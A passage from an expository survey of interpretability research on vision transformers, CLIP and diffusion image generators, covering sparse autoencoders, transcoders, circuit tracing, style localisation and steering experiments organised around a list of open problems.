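Even so, the lens gave Joseph and Nanda their most striking result when they applied the classifier to every patch as if it were the class token. In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labelled the cat's patches "cat" and the toilet's patches "toilet". The patch labels formed a rough segmentation, although the model had been trained only to label whole images. Some labels were wrong, such as "bagel" in the middle of a green apple. Joseph and Nanda also found that the cat's label changed from "dog" to "cat" across a single block.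 Results from early layers were poor, perhaps because those layers encode information in a different basis from the one the classifier uses. A tuned lens, which trains a separate readout for each block, could test this.

Joseph and Nanda also looked at attention patterns, as Nanda had suggested. Several first-layer heads had strikingly geometric patterns, including one for corners, one for edges and one that followed rows and columns. Head 4 of layer 11 was responsible for the switch from tabby cat to Border collie. It gathers information from the cat's ears and face into the class token.

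Their new problems build on these results and include tracing the complete cat–dog circuit, forcing attention to run in only one direction to see how the segmentation changes, looking for a visual counterpart of induction heads, and working out how local information reaches the class token.

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) turned the post's software into a library covering more than 75 image and video models, with over 80 trained SAEs. SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small use about 12 to 74 active features per token. Unexpectedly, SAEs for CLIP needed 500 or more per patch to reconstruct activations comparably well. One possible reason is that CLIP has only 50 positions, while GPT-2 has 1,024, about 20 times as many. If a picture and a full window of text hold similar amounts of information, which is a guess, then 500 features per patch is equivalent to about 25 per token,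 which is within the language range. Training methods designed for language may also be a poor fit for images.

### Replacing a transformer's activations with features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers a supervised vision transformer, CLIP, and DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images). It uses SAEs trained on the residual stream of every layer, with 6,600 features labelled by hand. In a blind comparison, researchers found features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer, and so did 16 non-experts. At 500 features per patch, a complete description of one image would be too long to read, so the paper averages each feature over all patches and follows only the most important connections.

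Some features in the supervised model's second layer were curve detectors. Each responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle, much like those in InceptionV1. In the circuit traced back from a later detector for upper-half curves, colour-contrast features fed a line detector, which fed a simpler curve detector. This is good evidence that different architectures learn the same circuits, as Nanda hoped. The analysis is less detailed than the InceptionV1 work because it didn't include reading the algorithm from the weights or building a replacement by hand.

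To build a circuit, the method starts with the features that matter most to a class score in the final layer and works backwards. For an earlier feature *u* and a later feature *d*, it estimates the importance of the connection as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where *m* is the class score and *u′* is the median activation of *u*. The first factor measures how much the later feature affects the score, the second how much the earlier feature affects the later one, and the third how far the earlier feature is from its usual value. At each layer the method keeps the *k* strongest features.

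Faithfulness measures how much of the model's score the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

For example, if the full model scores 10, an empty circuit scores 2 and the chosen circuit scores 8, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. The figures below are averages over circuits of different sizes on 1,500 photographs.

| Faithfulness (%) | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
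|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Best circuit of neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Best circuit of SAE features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

For CLIP, a circuit of neurons is barely better than random, while a circuit of features recovers most of the score. But a circuit can get the final score right even if its internal connections are wrong, so the paper also tests the connections by deleting features and measuring how much later features in the circuit fall. The average drop was about 54% for all three models, against 31 to 36% in random circuits, which shows that the connections are real but that other routes also matter.

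The method also helped find and remove misleading associations. For example, the supervised model associated graffiti with freight cars, and the circuit for a single image exposed the feature responsible. Deleting such features in seven classes made the model better at telling the real object from the misleading cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904 with almost no loss of overall accuracy, while an existing method that analyses the whole training set reached 0.917. However, the replacement model skips over attention and the MLPs, so it shows which features affect which without explaining how.

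Transcoders address the MLP half of this gap. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives an MLP's input and learns to predict its output through a few active features. It can therefore stand in for the MLP. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, used a version in which features from every layer up to *j* help to predict the MLP output at layer *j*:

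ŷⱼ = Σᵢ≤ⱼ zᵢ Wᵢ→ⱼ

The vector *zᵢ* contains the active features of layer *i*, and *Wᵢ→ⱼ* converts them into a contribution to layer *j*. These transcoders were trained on two CLIP vision transformers and then swapped in for the MLPs. On a 100-class set of photographs, the model with 32-pixel patches was originally 80.4% accurate. Replacing every MLP at the class token alone gave 80.9%, but replacing them at all positions gave 68.9%. With 16-pixel patches, replacement at all positions lowered accuracy less, from 84.3% to 80.9%.

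The class-token result is weaker than it looks, because the original MLPs still process the other 49 positions and attention carries their results to the class token. Replacing the MLPs at every position is a better test, and there small errors build up across layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues left attention unchanged throughout and name it as the next part to model.

### What the neurons in CLIP respond to

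*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) inspired problems 7.10 to 7.13. In it, Goh, Olah and colleagues mainly studied a different kind of CLIP model, whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50, so the paper was also an early contribution to problem 7.1. They looked at the last convolutional layer, where they judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable and another 18% polysemantic. Feature visualization worked on this model, but they had trouble using it on the largest CLIP models and did not know why.

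Many of the neurons respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". Others respond to regions, emotions, art styles or holidays. Goh and colleagues studied the Donald Trump neuron by hand-labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. At lower levels it also responded to associates such as Mike Pence, so it is more like a detector for a topic than for one face.

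Because CLIP responds to written words, text in an image can cause it to misclassify the image. When Goh and colleagues wrote "pizza" across a picture of a chihuahua, the model assigned pizza a probability of 84%. CLIP's associations can also be offensive, as with a neuron that links the Middle East with terrorism.

To connect the neurons with language, Goh and colleagues approximated the score between an image and a text as

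score ≈ xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where *x* contains the activations of the image neurons, *t* is the text's vector and *W* is a matrix of weights. With a fixed text, *Wt* gives the weight of each neuron in the score. For "I feel jealous", the largest weights went to neurons for success and grumpiness. As a check, they artificially raised the top neuron for each emotion on a blank image and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up.

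The formula also works in reverse. Goh and colleagues fixed one image neuron and used hill climbing to search for the text with the highest score, trying changes to a string and keeping those that raised it. For a "shocked" neuron, one result was "omg! ftheshockedcofphie". The published strings were the best of a set of 28, and many are only half readable, which is why Nanda asked for a better method in problem 7.13.

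Goh and colleagues did not settle problem 7.10, which is how sparse the weights between adjacent layers are. They did find that a classifier using an average of only three neurons per class put the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 56% of the time. A few neurons are therefore enough to read out a class, but this result doesn't show how earlier layers build those neurons. Studying only individual neurons may also miss some of what the model represents. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's shorter account of the work, reports that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, although the team found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that a direction or a more complicated shape in activation space held the information.

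### Attention heads labelled with text

Problem 7.12, on CLIP's attention heads, has the clearest answer of the four. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2024), Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt studied CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Their method uses the same additive structure as direct logit attribution, but splits the sum into smaller parts.

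The final class token is the sum of its starting value, the MLP outputs and the outputs of the attention heads. What a head writes to the class token is itself a weighted sum over positions. A linear map *P* then takes the result into the space CLIP shares between images and text. Leaving normalisation aside, the contribution of layer *l*, head *h* and position *i* is

c(l, h, i) = α(l, h, i) · P W(l, h) z(l, i)

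Here *z* is the vector at that position, *W* is the matrix the head applies to it, and *α* is the class token's attention weight on that position. A model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 50 positions has 7,200 such terms. Each term is a vector in the same space as CLIP's caption vectors, so its dot product with the vector for "a photo of a cat" is its contribution to the image's match with that caption.

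A researcher can then add up the terms by position to see which parts of the picture match the caption, or by layer to see which layers the representation comes from. According to Joseph and Nanda, the segmentation masks made from the sums by position were better than those of earlier methods that also needed no segmentation training. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt replaced components with their average outputs and found that the last few attention layers had most of the direct effect.

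Adding up the terms by head makes it possible to label each head. The method records a head's output on many images and searches a large pool of descriptions for the one whose direction explains the most variation. It then removes that direction from the data and repeats the search. A head whose list consists of "red", "green" and similar descriptions evidently deals with colour. Other heads specialise in shapes or locations. The labels can be used to find heads that carry a misleading cue, and removing those heads makes the model less dependent on that cue.

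The decomposition credits only the last component to write to the class token, so if an early neuron detects wheels and a late head passes this on, the head gets all the credit. The three researchers addressed this in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024). A second-order effect is the part of a neuron's influence that passes through later attention heads and then directly to the output. They approximated each neuron's effect with a single direction in the shared space and described that direction with a small set of texts. Many neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

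For 7.13, this method is an alternative to hill climbing and produces readable descriptions. It doesn't answer Nanda's follow-up question about language models, since it requires a space shared with images. It also describes how a neuron affects later layers, whereas 7.10 is about how earlier layers produce the neuron.

### Has anyone traced a circuit in CLIP?

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough causal tests of a CLIP circuit in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They asked how a model recognises abstract concepts such as anger, which have no appearance of their own. They suspected that concrete things stand in for them, as fire and an upset face do in an icon for "angry". They trained transcoders on CLIP and DINOv2 and traced the features that contributed to each answer. Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and objects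 became more important later. Icons containing the written word activated a separate pathway of text features, which fits the typographic attacks of 2021.

Ding and colleagues then added noise to the strongest paths in CLIP. When the disturbed features accounted for half of the circuit's measured flow, strong noise cut the probability of the correct answer about sevenfold. The same noise in matched random features had a far smaller effect, so the circuit is necessary. In a second test, they kept only the circuit, which was not quite sufficient. Adding back 3 to 4% of the highly active features outside it almost recovered the original score, whereas a random circuit of the same size failed even with all the outside features restored.

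The meaning of the features is less certain. A language model described what each icon showed, and the features' labels come from correlations with those descriptions. Human judges examined 300 of the strongest links between a concrete feature and an abstract concept. Where a majority agreed, 75% of the links showed a specific relation, compared with 23% for deliberately mismatched pairs.

This still falls short of what Nanda asked for in 7.11. For the curve circuit, researchers had a precise account of the neuron's input, could read the algorithm in the weights, and wrote their own weights to replace the circuit's. For CLIP, Ding and colleagues identified the important paths but not the computation along them, and the circuits from the residual replacement model have the same limitation. An equally rigorous result would probably have to start with something much simpler than anger, such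 as a curve detector in CLIP's early layers, for which a researcher could again draw the test images.

Researchers have meanwhile extended their methods to models that generate text about images. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, put transcoders into the language part of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and traced paths from image positions to the words of the model's answer. Replacing features for Mars with features for Earth changed the answer accordingly. Experts assembled each circuit by hand, and the paper has no quantitative evaluation of the circuits. For the separate image encoder, Yang and colleagues used only attention maps, which sometimes did not show the relevant part of the image.

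## Diffusion models that generate images

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. To train one, developers take a real image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The timestep *t* sets the amount of noise. As *t* rises, αₜ falls towards zero and the image disappears. At αₜ = 0.01, the image has a weight of 0.1 and the noise a weight of 0.995, so only the largest shapes are likely to remain visible. The network receives xₜ, *t* and a caption, and learns to estimate the noise ε. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes part of it and repeats, often for 20 to 50 steps.

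The caption first passes through a text encoder, which turns each token into a vector. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP for this. Its denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid in its "down" blocks, processes it in a middle block and enlarges it again in its "up" blocks. Skip connections carry information directly from the down blocks to the up blocks. The prompt reaches the image through cross-attention layers. Apart from a final linear map, the output of such a layer at image position *i* is

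Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V cⱼ

where *cⱼ* is the vector for token *j* and *W_V* is the layer's value matrix. The attention weight *aᵢⱼ* depends on how well the image position matches the token's key, *W_K cⱼ*. A position where a hat is forming can therefore draw on the word "hat".

A diffusion model runs the same weights dozens of times to generate an image, while a classifier runs only once. Each output becomes the next input, so a change at the first step alters every later input. A researcher who wants to know what caused a hat to appear in an image therefore has to choose a step to study, as well as a layer and a position. Diffusion models also lack the class scores that researchers can trace backwards in a classifier, so most studies use a second model, such as CLIP, to evaluate the finished image.

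### Are the neurons interpretable?

No one appears to have tried problem 7.16 as Nanda described it, by optimising an input until it excites a single neuron. The researcher would have to fix a timestep and a prompt, and the resulting picture might be mostly noise, since the network normally receives noisy images. With a generator, it is also easier to change a component and look at what the model generates.

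Researchers mostly used this method on SAE features instead of neurons. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that can produce an image in one step, which let them postpone the problem of repeated denoising. They switched off each of the 11 transformer blocks that contain cross-attention and picked the four with the greatest effect on the image. For each of the four, they trained SAEs on what the block adds to the residual stream, using images generated from 1.5 million prompts.

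To see what a feature did, the researchers collected the images that activated it most, made it stronger or weaker during generation, and turned it on by itself with an empty prompt. One test prompt described a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Suppressing one feature removed strings of lights from the background, and suppressing another changed the sloth's shirt.

Surkov and colleagues also compared the features with neurons. For each feature and neuron, they sampled ten images from the top 5% that activated it and used CLIP to measure how similar the ten were. Random images scored 0.57, and images generated from the same prompt scored 0.89.

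| Block | Apparent role | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Overall composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | Unclear, more abstract | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

On average, the neurons are more coherent than chance but less coherent than the SAE features, though the gap in the middle block is small. Nanda asked whether *any* neurons are clearly interpretable, and these averages don't rule that out.

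The roles in the table come partly from looking at pictures, but an editing test supports some of them. Surkov and colleagues ran the model twice from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They then selected the features that differed most between the two runs and moved them from one run to the other. Most of the selected features came from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for other edits. Few came from down.2.1, even though changing its features by hand had strong effects. The two runs share their noise and most of their prompt, so they probably share their composition too, which would leave few composition features to select.

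### Where a model represents style

Nanda's example for problem 7.17 was a neuron that activates on text like "in the style of Thomas Kinkade". Given the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh", the text encoder produces vectors for the artist's name, and every cross-attention layer multiplies them by its own key and value matrices. The style could therefore enter the image at one layer or at many.

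In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find which layers produce a given style. They generated an image normally, then generated it again with noise added to the vector for "Van Gogh" so that the style disappeared. They then repeated the damaged run while copying in one layer's activations from the normal run at every denoising step. If the style came back, they counted the layer as causal. They tested 560 captions that combined 80 objects with seven artists or styles.

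In the U-Net, many layers could restore the style. Its first self-attention layer, which moves information between image positions, was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer at the last token of the relevant phrase mattered for any of these properties. Editing that layer's output weights removed an artist's style in under a second.

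The result for the text encoder did not generalise. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no such single place in SDXL or in DeepFloyd, another image generator. They then gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers the prompt "a house in the style of a painting" while all the others still received the Van Gogh prompt. Changing the prompt for two layers was enough to remove the style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and SDXL required three of 70. Five people checked 132 pairs of images from several models, covering objects and facts as well as style, and confirmed the expected change about 93% of the time. In DeepFloyd, however, the layers that mattered depended on the prompt.

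The 2023 study found cross-attention layers unimportant for style, while the 2024 study found that a few of them control it. These findings are compatible because a style can depend on layers that can't restore it individually. The 2023 study tested whether one layer could restore the style by itself, and the 2024 study tested whether the style survived without a few layers.

Basu and colleagues then looked for neurons linked to style within the layers they had found in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared each neuron's activation on prompts with and without an artist's name and switched off the neurons whose activation differed most. Switching off 50 of 1,280 neurons weakened the style, and switching off 100 weakened it further. Image quality also suffered, probably because the same neurons carry other information.

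This is the most direct answer to 7.17, and it suggests that style is spread over dozens of neurons that also do other things. These "neurons" are simpler than the ones in InceptionV1. They are the outputs of the key and value matrices, so their activations depend only on the prompt and are the same at every denoising step. They show where information about Van Gogh enters the U-Net, but not how the U-Net turns it into brushstrokes.

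SAE features provide some evidence about that later part. When Surkov and colleagues turned on up.0.1 features with an empty prompt, the resulting images looked like textures, and CLIP matched them to the word "texture" slightly better than it did photographs of real textures. Applying such a feature to part of an image changed the surface there and left most of the rest alone. But an artist's style also includes subjects and composition, so a block that controls texture may not contain all of it.

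### Early, middle and late denoising steps

For problem 7.18, *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 denoising steps, with separate SAEs trained for the first, middle and last steps. To label the features, the researchers ran object detection and segmentation on finished images and gave a feature an object's name if it overlapped enough with that object.

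They then used the labels to predict where each object in a prompt would appear. They scored the predictions by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and actual regions share divided by the total area they cover. At the first step the score was already about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the final image still showed nothing recognisable. By the middle step the score had nearly levelled off. At later steps, the features mainly became more specific. In one picture of a church, the predicted region at the last step left out the doors and windows, probably because these had their own features by then.

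To test whether the features causally affect the image, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move objects into a chosen quarter of it by strengthening the objects' features there and weakening them elsewhere. They also added features for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes across whole images. They counted these style edits as successful if CLIP rated the edited image closer to the intended concept than the original.

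| Stage | Object in chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Overall change to image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Chance in the first column is 25%, so placement worked well only in the early stage. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Their success rates look high throughout because any rise in similarity counted as a success, so the average rise is more informative. Judging by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, early style edits changed the picture a great deal without giving it the intended style, while late ones changed it little.

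The comparison between stages isn't entirely fair. The edits for moving objects were ten times as strong in the early stage as in the middle one, because Tinaz and colleagues found that weaker early edits did not work consistently. They suspected that skip connections let information bypass the edit. The final stage also covered half as much of the process as each of the others. Still, the predictions of layout, which did not depend on any edit, also indicate that composition is mostly settled by the middle.

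None of this shows that different circuits act at different noise levels. The weights are the same at every step, so a feature for doors could become active late because the image now contains something like a door. Similarly, a curve detector is inactive on a blank image even though its circuit hasn't changed. Evidence for a change of circuit would have to show that the influence between components changes. The use of separate SAEs also makes it hard to tell whether features at different steps are the same, and Tinaz and colleagues could match them only by the similarity of their labels.

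Surkov and colleagues found more continuity across steps. Their SAEs, trained on one-step images, also reconstructed activations well throughout the original SDXL's 20-step process. The active features overlapped heavily between neighbouring steps, but this would also happen if they changed slowly over the whole process. When they edited SDXL during different parts of the process, features in the style block began to have an effect later than features in the composition block. This may mean that different parts of the network matter at different noise levels, but the evidence comes from example images.

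Newer generators make the question easier in one way, because many have replaced the U-Net and its skip connections with a transformer. In the first 19 blocks of FLUX.1, one of these diffusion transformers, image patches and prompt tokens have separate weights but share an attention layer, so the prompt's representation changes as the image's does. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in these blocks. They trained transcoders to replace the MLPs and gave them the timestep as an extra input. Without the timestep, the text-side transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

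Their method explains one feature at one position and one denoising step. It holds attention and normalisation fixed at the values they took in that run, which makes the remaining computation linear. Leaving out a scaling factor that depends on the timestep, an earlier feature's contribution is

A = z (g · d)

where *z* is its activation, *d* is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and *g* is the gradient of the target feature's input at that point. The contributions of all features, the original inputs and the transcoders' errors add up exactly to the target's input, apart from a constant. A researcher can therefore compare how much comes from the prompt and how much from the image.

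Mazur and colleagues found that the balance shifts from the prompt to the image as denoising proceeds. Earlier work had already observed this shift, but the graphs show it for each layer. The result also held in a second version of FLUX.1 and, less exactly, in Stable Diffusion 3.5. This work is closer to what Nanda asked, since it examines how features influence each other as well as which ones are active. However, the method holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why attention changes between steps. The graphs also leave out the 38 blocks after the first 19.

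### What steering can show

Much of the evidence above comes from steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and seeing how the image changes. Fel and colleagues extended this to curved sets of directions in SDXL. Their block-sparse method, which had found a single curve feature in InceptionV1, found a 16-dimensional block for pretzels in SDXL. They asked SDXL for a pretzel and held the block at a fixed value for four denoising steps. Different values gave different kinds of pretzel. For hats, men and coffee, they laid a grid over the curved cloud of activations and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring points tended to give similar images, but the axes of the grid had no clear meaning. They showed example images but reported no success rates.

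A direction that changes the image may not be one the model normally uses. If adding a vector makes an image look like a painting, later layers respond to that vector, but the model might ordinarily produce paintings in another way. A very strong edit can also push activations to values that never occur in normal use. Fel and colleagues reduced this risk with the pretzels by steering only to values the block had taken before.

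Another problem is that a successful edit shows that the activations contain the relevant information, but is weak evidence that the SAE has divided them into the parts the model uses. As a baseline in their editing test, Surkov and colleagues moved a block's entire output for the object from one run to the other, without using an SAE. This was also highly effective, although the SAE features did better in eight of nine kinds of edit.

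Removing a feature where it is naturally active, as with the strings of lights at the sloth's party, is a better test. Predicting from a circuit which edits will work is better still. Mazur and colleagues tried to correct cases where the model gave an object its usual colour instead of the requested one, and annotators judged the images without knowing which had been edited. Editing the features in the traced circuit succeeded more often than editing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than editing features chosen only because they were active at the same time.
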